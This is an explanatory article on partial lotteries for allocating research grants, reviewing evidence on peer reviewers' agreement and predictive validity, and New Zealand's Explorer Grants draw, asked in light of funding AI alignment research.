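# Lotteries in research grant funding, and whether they suit AI alignment

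## How grants are chosen and where a draw can enter

A research funding lottery awards grants partly by random draw. Most funders choose projects by peer review. Researchers in the same field score and rank the proposals, and the funder pays for as many as its budget allows. Since 2013 about a dozen funders, including public agencies in New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain, have left some of these decisions to chance. Reviewers still make the rest, so the arrangement is usually called a partial lottery. Funders also call it partial randomisation or a modified lottery.

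Supporters of lotteries start from an old complaint that peer reviewers cannot tell which of many good proposals will lead to good research. The complaint applies most strongly to young fields such as AI alignment, where experts disagree about which research is promising.

### From submission to the funding line

Suppose a funder has money for 20 grants and receives 100 proposals, one of them from a biologist. Staff check that she is eligible and send her proposal to two or three outside specialists, who return written comments and a score. A panel of researchers then reads the reviews, grades every proposal and ranks all 100. The funder works down the list until the money runs out, at a point called the funding line. Eight proposals, in places 17 to 24, have the same grade. The panel discusses these again and ranks the biologist's proposal 23rd, so she gets no grant.

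Real competitions use variations of this pattern. *Research Funding* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016) describes the procedure at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. Only two or three panel members read each application closely. The NIH converts the panel's score to a percentile and funds applications up to a cutoff called the payline. When the NIH designed the system, the payline covered more than 50% of applications; by 2016 it covered around 10% in some of its institutes. The reviewing office alone cost $110 million a year and called on more than 24,000 scientists to judge some 75,000 applications.

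The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, adds an interview. Panel members first score the project on a numerical scale, then give the applicant a verbal grade that does not count towards the initial ranking, according to the council's president (Leptin, 2024, *Evaluation of research proposals*). The panel meets to draw up a shortlist, and meets again to interview applicants and fix the final order. In a letter to applicants, the ERC (2026) said that this had worked well with 50 to 150 proposals per panel, but that some panels now had more than 250. The council received 7,710 applications for at most 373 of its 2027 Starting Grants, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60% as Projected Success Rate Falls* (2026). That implies a success rate of about 4.8%, down from 8.8% a year earlier. Wider eligibility rules explain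 part of the increase in applications, and AI tools have made application text easier to produce.

### Four places for a draw

A draw could enter the biologist's competition at four points. A tie-break draw near the funding line changes the process least. The panel ranks the proposals as before, and the funder pays for the first 16. The funder then draws four winners from the eight proposals with equal grades, which an ordinary panel would have argued about. Funders differ in how they decide that proposals are too close to separate, and a looser rule makes the draw larger.

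A funder can also combine a draw with a panel's own picks. Of 100 proposals, for example, the panel might select 12 outstanding ones for direct funding and reject 40 as unfit. The funder then draws eight winners from the remaining 48, which are called the pool.

If the funder drops the direct awards, the panel only decides which proposals are good enough to enter the draw. Sixty pass this screen, and the funder allocates all 20 grants among them by lot, so the panel's favourite has the same odds as a proposal that barely passed.

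The last option is to hold the draw before review. The funder picks 50 of the 100 proposals at random, and the panel ranks those 50 and funds the best 20. The other 50 are rejected unread, which halves the panel's work, but the 50 drawn still go through ordinary peer review.

In *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024) sorted such procedures into five types by how much they leave to chance, from Type 0 (ordinary peer review) to Type 4 (a full lottery without reviewers). They classed a draw before review as a hybrid, since it is a full lottery followed by peer review, and knew of it only as a proposal. The table shows their types alongside the example's odds for the panel's favourite and the biologist in 23rd place.

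| Where the draw comes | Type | Odds, 1st place | Odds, 23rd place | Funders listed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draw | 0 | certain | none | Most funders |
| Near the funding line | 1 | certain | 1 in 2 | Science Foundation Ireland; Research Council of Norway; Swiss National Science Foundation; Britain's Natural Environment Research Council |
| Beside a jury's own picks | 2 | certain | 1 in 6 | Volkswagen Foundation (Germany); Austrian Science Fund; Novo Nordisk Foundation (Denmark) |
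| Among all fundable proposals | 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | Health Research Council of New Zealand; British Academy; Science for Technological Innovation (New Zealand); Canada's New Frontiers in Research Fund |
| Before review | Hybrid of 4 and 0 | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 2 | None |
| No review at all | 4 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | None |

Every scheme that Feliciani and colleagues found gave all proposals in the pool equal odds. A funder could instead give some proposals better odds, for instance to favour applicants from underrepresented groups.

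Feliciani and colleagues simulated competitions among 100 proposals to test how much the place of the draw matters. Each proposal had a reference grade, the one its panel would give with unlimited time and knowledge. The simulated panel worked with that grade plus some random error and a bias towards certain applicants. When a draw only broke ties, awards tracked both the reference grades and the bias almost exactly as closely as under ordinary review. When the draw covered all fundable proposals, both had less influence. When a jury picked some winners and a draw chose the rest, the results resembled ordinary review if 10% of awards were left to chance, and a draw among all fundable proposals if 90% were. Feliciani and colleagues found nothing in the literature that explained or justified the share a funder chose, though their results suggest that this share matters more than the decision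 to hold a lottery at all.

One result changed when the simulated funder could pay for a quarter of proposals instead of half and set a higher bar. Many strong proposals then tied at the funding line, and tie-break draws spread awards more evenly than a scheme with a 10% share for chance. All the results follow from assumptions about error and bias. The simulation also uses the panel's own considered opinion as its yardstick, so it measures how far a draw departs from what reviewers think, not whether they were right.

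### Early proposals

Feliciani and colleagues trace the modern debate to Greenberg, who in 1998 proposed replacing review panels with a lottery among all qualified applicants. No funder is known to have tried this. Later proposals kept the reviewers but differed in which of their decisions a draw would replace.

In *Focal randomisation*, the economist Elise Brezis (2007) proposed a partial lottery to help unconventional ideas get funded. She distinguished innovations, which are new uses of a known technology, from inventions, whose consequences nobody can foresee. Specialists can judge an innovation's value if they take the time. They tend to undervalue inventions, and they disagree about them because some specialists have more imagination than others. Under her rule, the funder accepts projects that all referees rank at the top, rejects those that all referees rank at the bottom, and draws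 lots among those on which they disagree.

She illustrated the rule with ten hypothetical projects and enough money to fund four. The best project is an invention worth 310 units, but its three referees value it at 90 on average, so an ordinary ranking leaves it out. The four projects chosen by ordinary review are worth 675 units in total. Under her rule, three projects win outright and the fourth is drawn from three candidates, including the invention, which raises the expected total to 742. With perfect foresight, the total would be 870. The gain depends on her premise that inventions return more on average than innovations do. If the disputed projects were mostly bad ideas with one enthusiastic referee each, the same draw would lower the expected total.

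Her pool also differs from that of a tie-break draw. It consists of proposals that referees disagree about, whereas a tie-break draw includes any proposal whose overall grade is close to the funding line, even if every reviewer gave it the same middling mark.

Fang and Casadevall, both microbiologists, were more concerned with bias and wasted effort. They argued that panels can weed out infeasible or badly conceived proposals but cannot rank the good ones, so the NIH was already running a lottery "without the benefits of being random". Under their plan, reviewers would select two to three times as many applications as the budget could fund, and a computer would draw the winners. With a payline of 10%, the top 20 to 30% of applications would enter. Applicants who lost could enter the next draw four months later without rewriting anything, but each researcher could enter only one application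 per draw. Only applicants rejected at the screening stage would receive written criticism. New investigators could have a separate draw with better odds, and NIH staff could still intervene for someone who repeatedly qualified but lost.

By then a government funder, the Health Research Council of New Zealand, was already doing something similar. It had adopted a draw in 2013, the earliest case recorded in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025).

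### What funders want from a draw

One stated aim of using a draw is to reduce work. A panel that only decides whether each proposal is fundable can skip the ranking, and one that breaks ties by draw can skip its last and most tiring argument. Another aim is to reduce bias, since a random draw gives every proposal in the pool the same odds, whoever wrote it and wherever they work. The European University Association's deputy director for research, quoted in Science|Business' *Commission will test lotteries to award funds*, mentioned both reduced bias and fewer bottlenecks in selection, though she wanted draws only between equally rated proposals at the funding line.

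Funders also hope for more unusual research. Leptin reports that participants at a 2022 ERC workshop suggested applicants might submit riskier ideas if chance played some part. They observed that panels often agree on the best and worst proposals but less often on the "grey areas" between, where subjective factors may weigh more than quality. Another aim is therefore to be open about the role of chance. If luck already decides who wins in the middle of the ranking, a draw makes that public, and losing applicants need not conclude that their work was worse.

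Barnett (2016), in *Funding by lottery*, argued that a random draw also helps funders measure what their money achieved, because winners and losers differ only by luck and the funder can follow both groups. He warned that collecting enough cases might take a decade or more. Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues, in *Research funder's handbook*, write that research funders seldom run such tests on themselves, and that a pilot scheme counts as an experiment only if someone has planned in advance how to learn from it.

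### How many funders use one

Feliciani and colleagues listed eleven funders that had used a draw in at least some of their programmes by August 2024. They left out a twelfth, the Foundational Questions Institute in the United States, because it had published too little about its method. The number using a draw today could be higher or lower, because the list includes past schemes and other funders were considering draws at the time. The European Commission plans to test tie-break draws in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

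Published lists also conflict on how funders use a draw. Goldberg and colleagues say the Volkswagen Foundation and Science Foundation Ireland draw from all proposals above a threshold. Feliciani and colleagues say the Volkswagen Foundation funds a jury's picks directly and Science Foundation Ireland uses a draw only to break ties.

The ERC appears to have considered a lottery but not to run one, although Goldberg and colleagues also name it as a user, which would make it one of the most prominent. They cite an ERC magazine article entitled "Peer review not perfect but still the best system that we have". Leptin wrote in 2024 that the ERC's governing body had looked at partial randomisation and would go on discussing it, but she reported no decision to adopt it. Under the ERC's April 2026 letter, panels still decide the final ranking after interviews. To reduce the flood of applications, the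 ERC made unsuccessful applicants wait longer before reapplying, but after protests it withdrew most of the new limits within two weeks (ERC, 2026). Neither letter mentions a draw.

### When reviewers cannot judge promise

The case for a draw depends on how good the reviewers are, which can be judged by their reliability and their predictive validity. Reliability is how consistently different reviewers or panels judge the same proposal. If a second panel would have placed the biologist 12th instead of 23rd, she lost because of who happened to read her proposal. Predictive validity is how well review scores forecast the later results of the research. A panel can be reliable and still predict badly, for example when its members share a mistaken idea of what will work.

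Both may be harder to achieve in a preparadigmatic field, where researchers do not yet share methods, standards of success or a view of the central problems. The question for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, is whether a draw suits a field where reviewers cannot judge which proposals are promising.

If review scores don't predict later results, a funder loses nothing by drawing lots instead, and it saves the cost of scoring. But Fang and Casadevall's plan assumes that reviewers who are bad at ranking good proposals can still reject hopeless ones. Where a field has no agreed standards, the same reviewers may fail at both, and a draw cannot help a proposal they have already screened out. Brezis's rule has a different problem in such a field, because it sends every disputed proposal into the draw. If the field is divided over its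 central problems, that could be nearly all of them.

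## How far grant reviewers agree, and what their scores predict

Researchers measure reliability by checking whether different reviewers agree on the same proposals. They measure predictive validity by following funded projects for years to see whether those with better scores achieved more. Supporters of lotteries often quote the most negative findings on both, but many of these come from samples that contain only good proposals, which makes reviewers look worse than they are.

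### Measuring reliability

Most studies express reliability as an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than from reviewers scoring the same proposal differently. Suppose two reviewers give three proposals scores of 2 and 3, 5 and 6, and 8 and 9. The reviewers are always one point apart, but the proposals differ by much more, so the intraclass correlation is about 0.95. If the scores were instead 5 and 6, 6 and 5, and 5 and 6, the reviewers would still be one point apart, but every proposal would average 5.5, so the intraclass correlation would be zero.

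Statisticians write the variance between proposals as τ² and the variance between reviewers of the same proposal as σ². One reviewer's score has a reliability of τ² / (τ² + σ²). Averaging the scores of n reviewers divides σ² by n, so the average has a reliability of τ² / (τ² + σ²/n). With τ² = 1 and σ² = 2, a single score has a reliability of 0.33, and the average of three scores has a reliability of 0.6. Reviewers at the NIH come close to these values.

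### Second opinions on the same proposals

The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole and the statistician Gary Simon published the best-known early test of how far grant reviewers agree in 1981. They took 150 proposals on which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently decided, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of the proposals in each field. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences sent every proposal to about four new reviewers. The new scores implied the opposite decision for a quarter of the proposals, whereas random scores would have done so for half. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that whether a proposal is funded depends about half on the project and the applicant, and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

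Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that Cole, Cole and Simon had made ordinary disagreement sound like a lottery. They had ranked the proposals in each field by their old and new average scores and counted a reversal whenever a proposal moved between the top and bottom halves, because the NSF never made a second decision. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics, and Harnad argued that the count of reversals added nothing to these figures. He was largely right, because if scores follow a normal distribution, any two sets that correlate at 0.6 will put about 30% of proposals in opposite halves, slightly more than the quarter that did so in the NSF experiment.

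Whether a correlation of 0.6 is good enough depends on what share of proposals the funder can afford. On the same assumption, two panels that each fund half of the proposals would share about 70% of their winners. If each funded a fifth, they would share about 50%, and if each funded a tenth, about 40%. Random selections would share 50%, 20% and 10%, so the panels agree more often than chance at all three funding rates. But when each funds only a tenth, each panel would reject most of the other's winners.

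### Building new panels from old scores

Few funders will pay for a second panel to score the same proposals. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, simulated a second panel with scores from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. In 2009, 45 panels of seven to 13 members scored 2,705 proposals, and the council funded 620 of them. For each proposal, the researchers drew a new set of scores at random from the original ones, so one member's score might count twice and another's not at all. They then ranked the proposals again, and repeated the procedure many times to see which ones stayed above the funding line.

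Of the proposals, 255 (9%) won in every draw, 1,662 (61%) never won, and the remaining 788 won in some draws and lost in others. Of the 620 proposals that the council had funded, 365 (59%) lost at least once. Lottery supporters quote this 59% figure most.

The 59% includes every winning proposal that lost in at least one simulated draw, so it does not show that most winners would have lost under another panel. The method can also understate how much panels differ, because it reuses the scores of reviewers who heard the same discussion. Graves and colleagues expected two independent panels to differ more than their simulated ones did.

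Reliability varied widely between the Australian panels. On the least consistent panel, only one proposal always won, and another ranged from fifth place to last. On the most consistent panel, all members agreed on the scores of six proposals, which won every time. A funder-wide average can therefore hide panels whose rankings are quite stable.

### What discussion adds

The evidence suggests that discussion mostly makes members of the same panel agree with each other, rather than correcting individual reviewers' errors. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned reviewers to two panels, which scored the same 65 proposals. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that the two panels' scores after their meetings agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores did.

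Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, presented a similar result from mock NIH panels. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, because each panel had reached a different shared view. All the applications had already won NIH funding, so the panels were trying to distinguish between proposals that were probably quite similar.

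Discussion still changes outcomes. Wang cites work by Carpenter and colleagues (2015) in which discussion moved about one in ten applications across a likely funding line, more often down than up. A funder cannot tell from a panel's consensus whether those changes were improvements, and would need a second panel or the results of the research to find out.

### A reliability of zero

In a study published in 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to judge 25 NIH applications under the agency's usual procedures, and obtained 83 ratings. Agreement between reviewers, measured by the intraclass correlation, was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. The reviewers also disagreed about how many strengths and weaknesses justified a particular score. A press release, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), described a partial lottery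 as one possible response. The NIH had funded all 25 applications, so the sample included no bad ones, and the press release's headline was more accurate than the later claim by others that peer review is completely arbitrary.

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) collected far more reviews. They had 412 scientists judge 48 applications for the R01, the NIH's standard project grant, with about 26 reviews of each. The NIH had funded half of the applications at the first attempt and initially rejected the other half, which the reviewers saw in their rejected versions. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Judgments of a project's significance were less reliable and would need 17 to 21. Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, perhaps because they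 can count publications and past grants. But this sample, too, had few weak proposals, since the NIH eventually funded revised versions of all the rejected ones.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed how much such samples can distort the result through range restriction. In the earlier example, τ² was 1, σ² was 2, and three reviewers had a reliability of 0.6. If a researcher keeps only the better proposals, τ² might fall to 0.25. The reviewers are just as careful and σ² is still 2, but their reliability drops to 0.27.

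To test this, Erosheva and colleagues used scores for the full range of submissions. They had a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, and all 72 applications from three rounds of a biomedical programme that the American Institute of Biological Sciences reviewed. A single reviewer had a reliability of 0.34 at the NIH and 0.37 at the institute, rising to 0.61 and 0.64 for the average of three reviewers. The estimate for a single reviewer fell to zero when they kept less than about the top 70% of applications, or less than about the bottom 45%. Reviewers therefore seem better at telling weak proposals apart than strong ones. When each proposal has only two or three reviews, the usual statistical method can also return an estimate of exactly zero even though the true reliability is higher.

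Range restriction may not explain the whole gap. Erosheva and colleagues chose their top group using the same scores they then analysed, which narrows the spread of the averages more than selecting on separate scores would. Pier's 25 applications were selected through earlier NIH decisions, and were roughly the top 18% of submissions. If quality and reviewer error are normally distributed, and reviewers disagree equally about good and bad proposals, selecting the top 18% on three other reviewers' scores would lower the reliability of one new reviewer from 0.34 to about 0.2. That is above the upper end of Pier's interval, and well above the 0.08 or so that Forscher and colleagues' figures imply for a single reviewer. Perhaps reviewers disagree more about strong proposals, or take less care when their scores don't affect funding.

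### The largest data set

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from real funding decisions by four Norwegian funders and kept 89,284 for their main analysis. Single reviewers' scores had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29, and an application's average score had a reliability between 0.50 and 0.65.

The table compares these results. Values marked "about" follow from the published ones by the formula above.

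| Proposals | Study | Range of quality | One reviewer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,076, NIH | Erosheva and colleagues | All submissions | 0.34 | 0.61 (3 reviewers) |
| 72, biomedical programme | Erosheva and colleagues | All submissions | 0.37 | 0.64 (3 reviewers) |
| 24,690, four Norwegian funders | Hesselberg and colleagues | All with two or more comparable reviews | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.65 (3 to 5 reviewers) |
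| 150, NSF | Cole, Cole and Simon | Half funded, half rejected | about 0.3 | 0.60 to 0.66 (about 4 reviewers) |
| 48, NIH | Forscher and colleagues | Funded at once or after revision | about 0.08 | 0.2 (3 reviewers) |
| 25, NIH | Pier and colleagues | Funded only | 0 | 0 (2 to 4 reviewers) |

When the sample includes weak proposals, a typical panel's average score has a reliability of 0.5 to 0.65. Erosheva and colleagues call 0.6 good, following one rule of thumb. But Hesselberg and colleagues require 0.75 for "good", and estimate that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach it.

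Training reviewers would probably not eliminate their disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing every reviewer's habit of being harsh or generous would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Disagreement was about 15% higher among specialists in an application's field than among general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Specialists may notice problems on which informed people differ, or they may receive the most complex applications.

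The Norwegian data include a real case like the three proposals that all averaged 5.5. Of the four groups, reviewers at the Foundation Dam, a funder, gave the closest scores but had the lowest single-reviewer reliability, 0.18, because all the applications scored much alike. The same caution applies to the most favourable result on agreement. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found very high agreement among reviewers of an EU fellowship scheme, and thought the proposals' high quality might partly explain it. If nearly all proposals score well, reviewers can agree closely without distinguishing the better ones from the worse.

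### Two selections from 140 proposals

In 2024 the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, ran something close to the experiment that Graves and colleagues had wanted. It ran two selections on the same 140 proposals to its Open Up programme, which supports exploratory projects across disciplines in the humanities and social sciences. *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the result.

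In the conventional selection, staff removed half of the proposals, eight panellists reviewed the other 70, and the panel discussed 42 and recommended 11. In the other selection, 323 applicants reviewed one another's proposals without discussion, and each proposal received about ten reviews. The foundation dropped each proposal's highest and lowest scores, averaged the rest and selected the top ten. Only three proposals won in both selections, though two random selections would share fewer than one on average.

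The two selections differed mainly in which of the good proposals should win, and matched much better on which proposals deserved a serious look. Nine of the applicants' ten choices had survived the staff's shortlisting, and the panel had discussed eight of them. Ten random choices would have included five shortlisted proposals and three that the panel had discussed.

Butters and colleagues also resampled the applicants' scores, using the method of Graves and colleagues. On average, between five and six of the ten winners kept their places. No proposal won every time, and about three-quarters of the 140 won at least once. Differences between proposals accounted for only 8.9% of the variation in scores, and reviewers' general harshness or generosity for 20%. By the formula above, the plain average of ten such scores has a reliability of about 0.5. The Norwegian funders reach that with three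 to five reviewers.

Range restriction cannot explain these low figures, because the applicants scored the full range of proposals, from best to worst. But these applicants were competing with one another, and a few gave scores far below everyone else's. Without the highest and lowest scores, the share due to proposals rises to 19.1%, though removing extreme scores would raise it in almost any dataset. The kind of research may also matter. Open Up applicants are asked to propose work that opens new questions, and reviewers may have had fewer shared standards for judging it than an NIH panel has for a conventional biomedical project.

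### Do better scores go with better results?

Reliable scores are useful to a funder only if they predict how the research turns out. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) is the largest test of this, covering more than 130,000 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. On average, a score one standard deviation worse went with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage, which suggests that the panels had noticed something a funder could not have learned from a CV.

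Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of the same grants that had scored in the top 20% of applications. Within this group, the scores did not separate more productive projects from less productive ones well. The earlier study had covered a wider range of scores, but still only grants that the NIH had awarded. The Scientist's *NIH Grant Reviews Don’t Predict Success* mistakenly said that it had covered all proposals, both high- and low-ranked, and gave this as the reason for the contrast.

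The two results are compatible. Li and Agha compared average outcomes across a sample large enough to reveal even a small difference. Suppose that grants with a typical score average 100 citations and those one standard deviation worse average 85. If individual grants range from almost no citations to several hundred, then in a pair of grants, the one with the better score will often receive fewer citations. A funder choosing between two applications near its funding line has to compare individual grants, which is harder than comparing averages.

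As Wang reports, Lauer and colleagues (2015) tested whether review scores could separate grants that led to a paper among the most cited 10% from grants that did not. They studied 6,873 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH. They measured success by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen grant with a highly cited paper had a better score than a randomly chosen grant without one. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The institute's panels scored 0.52.

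Most smaller studies have similar results. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall cite two that found no correlation between review scores and later productivity. One covered more than 400 grant renewals at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, and the other covered 1,492 heart, lung and blood grants. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders*, a Hungarian study, reports correlations near zero between review scores and later publications. However, Gallo and colleagues (2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations among 227 biomedical projects. Wang also cites Guthrie and colleagues (2018), who reviewed 105 studies and concluded that grant peer review is at best a weak predictor of later performance.

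### The missing results of rejected proposals

Lindner and Nakamura (2015) objected that studies of funded grants cannot test predictive validity, because the funding line removes most low-scoring applications before anyone can see their results. A funder may support a few projects from below the line, but it does not pick them at random. It may also change a project after the review, so that the score applies to a plan nobody carried out. The 227 projects in the biomedical exception, for example, were chosen from 2,063 applications (Barnett and colleagues, 2018, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*), and nobody knows what the other 1,836 would have produced.

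If scores are equally informative at every level, the effect of range restriction can be calculated. A correlation of 0.3 across all applications would shrink to about 0.15 among the top fifth. Some weak results remain weak after correcting for this. An area under the curve of 0.52 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04. Even if the heart institute had funded only the top fifth of its applications, the correction would raise that correlation to less than 0.1.

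That calculation assumes that scores are no more informative among rejected proposals than among funded ones, which is disputed. Panels may be good at spotting projects that would fail but poor at comparing those that would succeed. Scores would then correlate substantially with outcomes below the funding line and hardly at all above it, so studies of funded grants would miss most of the panels' value. The reliability data make this plausible, since reviewers agree more about how weak proposals compare with one another than about how strong ones do.

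In 2009 the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the economic stimulus law, gave the NIH extra money. The NIH's heart institute used some of it to fund 165 R01 grants that would normally have ranked too low, alongside 458 that had met the usual standard. Danthi and colleagues (2015) found that the 165 grants had shorter terms and smaller budgets, but that their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of the other 458.

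This is better evidence than another correlation among winners, though it extends only slightly beyond them. The institute did not choose the 165 at random from the applications it would otherwise have rejected. Measuring impact per dollar can also favour small grants, if the first part of a budget buys more citations than the last. Wang notes that finding no clear difference does not establish that the groups were equal. The result does suggest that the funding line had not separated good science from bad. Machine-learning conferences allow a wider comparison, because some publish the scores of rejected papers that later appear elsewhere, but their reviewers judge finished work rather than proposals.

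### Unreliable scores and uninformative scores

Reviewers' scores can contain information even when reviewers disagree, though lottery supporters sometimes treat low agreement as proof that reviewers know nothing. Averaging over more reviewers removes some of the random error and leaves the information. But if the scores measure something unrelated to a project's merit, a larger panel only measures it more precisely. This may happen when reviewers count publications. Forscher and colleagues point out that reviewers who do this will agree with one another, whether or not the count identifies the better project.

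Unreliable reviewing cannot be the only reason the heart institute's scores predicted so little. A score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. The average score of three NIH reviewers has a reliability of about 0.6, which limits the correlation to about 0.77. Even Forscher's figure of 0.2 would allow a correlation of up to 0.45. The heart institute's correlation was 0.04, far below either limit. The panels may have valued qualities that citations do not capture, or much of what makes a project succeed may be unknowable when the applicant writes the proposal.

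These explanations call for different remedies. If noise is the main problem, a funder can hire more reviewers. Graves and colleagues estimated that enlarging the Australian panels to 11 members would cost about A$18,500, only 3% of an average grant, for each additional decision that random variation was unlikely to overturn. If nobody can foresee a project's results, hiring more reviewers would waste money, and a lottery would choose just as well. Disagreement may also be useful. Harnad argued that some of it is essential to science, and a panel whose members notice different faults can find more of them together than any one member would alone.

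The range restriction objection defeats the broad claim that peer review is arbitrary. Reviewers sort the full set of submissions far better than chance, and several findings suggest that they are most useful for rejecting proposals. In the Australian simulation, 61% of proposals never won funding. Graves and colleagues cite an older comparison of two review procedures for 248 proposals. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the procedures was 0.29 on the full ranking and 0.44 on whether a proposal was clearly fundable.

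*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo and colleagues, 2016) reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal was fundable in 81 to 82% of cases for poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% for the best. These figures are weaker evidence of agreement about poor applications than they seem, because the bar for funding was near the top of the scale. Two reviewers could give a poor application very different scores and still both place it below the bar. When the researchers compared the scores themselves, reviewers differed more on the poorer applications.

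The same objection is much weaker against the case for a tie-break draw, because proposals near a funding line are similar in quality. Low reliability among those proposals is a poor measure of peer review as a whole, but it describes the choice the panel has to make there. A draw among all fundable proposals needs more support, because they vary much more in quality and reviewers' scores may still carry information about those differences.

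Almost all the evidence on what reviewers' scores predict comes from citation or publication counts for biomedical grants, in fields whose researchers largely share their methods. The Open Up programme is the closest case here to a field without shared methods. Reviewers in its two selections chose only three of the same winners, but they largely agreed on which proposals belonged on a shortlist.

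## New Zealand: a draw among all proposals judged fundable

The Health Research Council of New Zealand (HRC), the government's main funder of health research, has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013. Panels decide only which proposals are fundable, and a random draw chooses among them. This approach makes sense if panels are better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking good ones. The scheme has also produced the first randomised experiment on whether medical research grants make researchers more productive.

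### From application to draw

Explorer Grants support ideas too undeveloped for the HRC's other schemes, which expect a clear rationale and supporting data. Each grant pays NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000 in 2020) over up to two years, and the scheme takes about 2% of the HRC's annual funding. Liu, Choy and colleagues write in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020) that the HRC thought it difficult, and perhaps inappropriate, to score risky proposals with unpredictable outcomes. The council saw a draw as a fair and transparent way to choose between them.

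Suppose the biologist whose conventional proposal came 23rd works in New Zealand and has an untested idea about a disease. She describes it in six pages without naming herself or her university. The HRC sends the application to one of four three-member panels. If a member recognises her as the author, someone else votes instead.

Each panel member votes yes or no on two criteria. The proposal must be potentially transformative, meaning it could radically change what is known or open a new line of research, rather than just take the next step in an existing one. It must also be viable, with suitable methods and a realistic prospect of progress within the grant's term. The panel gives no scores and consults no outside reviewers.

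If at least two members vote yes, the proposal enters the pool. HRC staff give every proposal in the pool a random number in Microsoft Excel, sort the numbers from smallest to largest, and fund proposals in that order until the money runs out. The biologist then learns that her application was "Declined", "Fundable but not funded" or "Funded". If she loses, she can apply again in a later year.

A proposal that two of the three members support has the same chance of funding as one that all three support, but a proposal with only one supporter has no chance. Under Brezis's rule, one supporter would be enough to enter it in the draw. The HRC's rule therefore makes it harder to fund an idea that most reviewers dislike, even though the scheme exists to fund ideas that may be hard to accept.

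### What the panels and the draw decided

Liu and colleagues published the outcome of each round from 2013 to 2019. The percentages in the table follow from their counts.

| Year | Applications | Entered the pool | Won the draw | Lost the draw | Share entering the pool | Share of pool funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 | 14 | 15% | 18% |
| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 25% | 67% |
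| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 16% | 57% |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 24% | 100% |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 38% | 85% |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 17% | 100% |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 | 9 | 31% | 63% |
| Total | 394 | 86 | 56 | 30 | 22% | 65% |

The panels did most of the selecting. They rejected 308 of the 394 applications, and the HRC funded 56 of the remaining 86 by random draw. Panel rejections accounted for 91% of the 338 unsuccessful applications. Nearly half of the 30 that lost in the draw were from 2013, when the HRC funded only three of 17 fundable proposals. In 2016 and 2018 it funded every fundable proposal, so the draw made no difference.

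Feliciani and colleagues class Explorer Grants among the schemes that leave most to chance. That is true of the scheme's rules, but in practice the role of chance depends on how many proposals pass the screen and how many of those the funder can afford. From 2014 to 2019, a proposal that passed the screen had a 77% chance of a grant. An ordinary competition that funded the top 14% of applications would have made the same number of awards, and many might have gone to the same people.

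These counts cannot show whether the panels rejected the right applications. If every panel member had ignored the applications and voted yes at random 30% of the time, about 22% of applications would still have received two or more yes votes. Liu and colleagues report the outcomes but not the individual votes, so readers cannot tell how often members agreed.

Luck probably also affects which applications pass the screen. If two HRC panels each passed about a fifth of applications, and agreed as well as trios of NIH reviewers do across all submissions, each would reject roughly half of the applications the other passed. Agreement could well be lower, because a yes or no carries less information than a score, and because Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agree less about a project's significance than about its overall merit.

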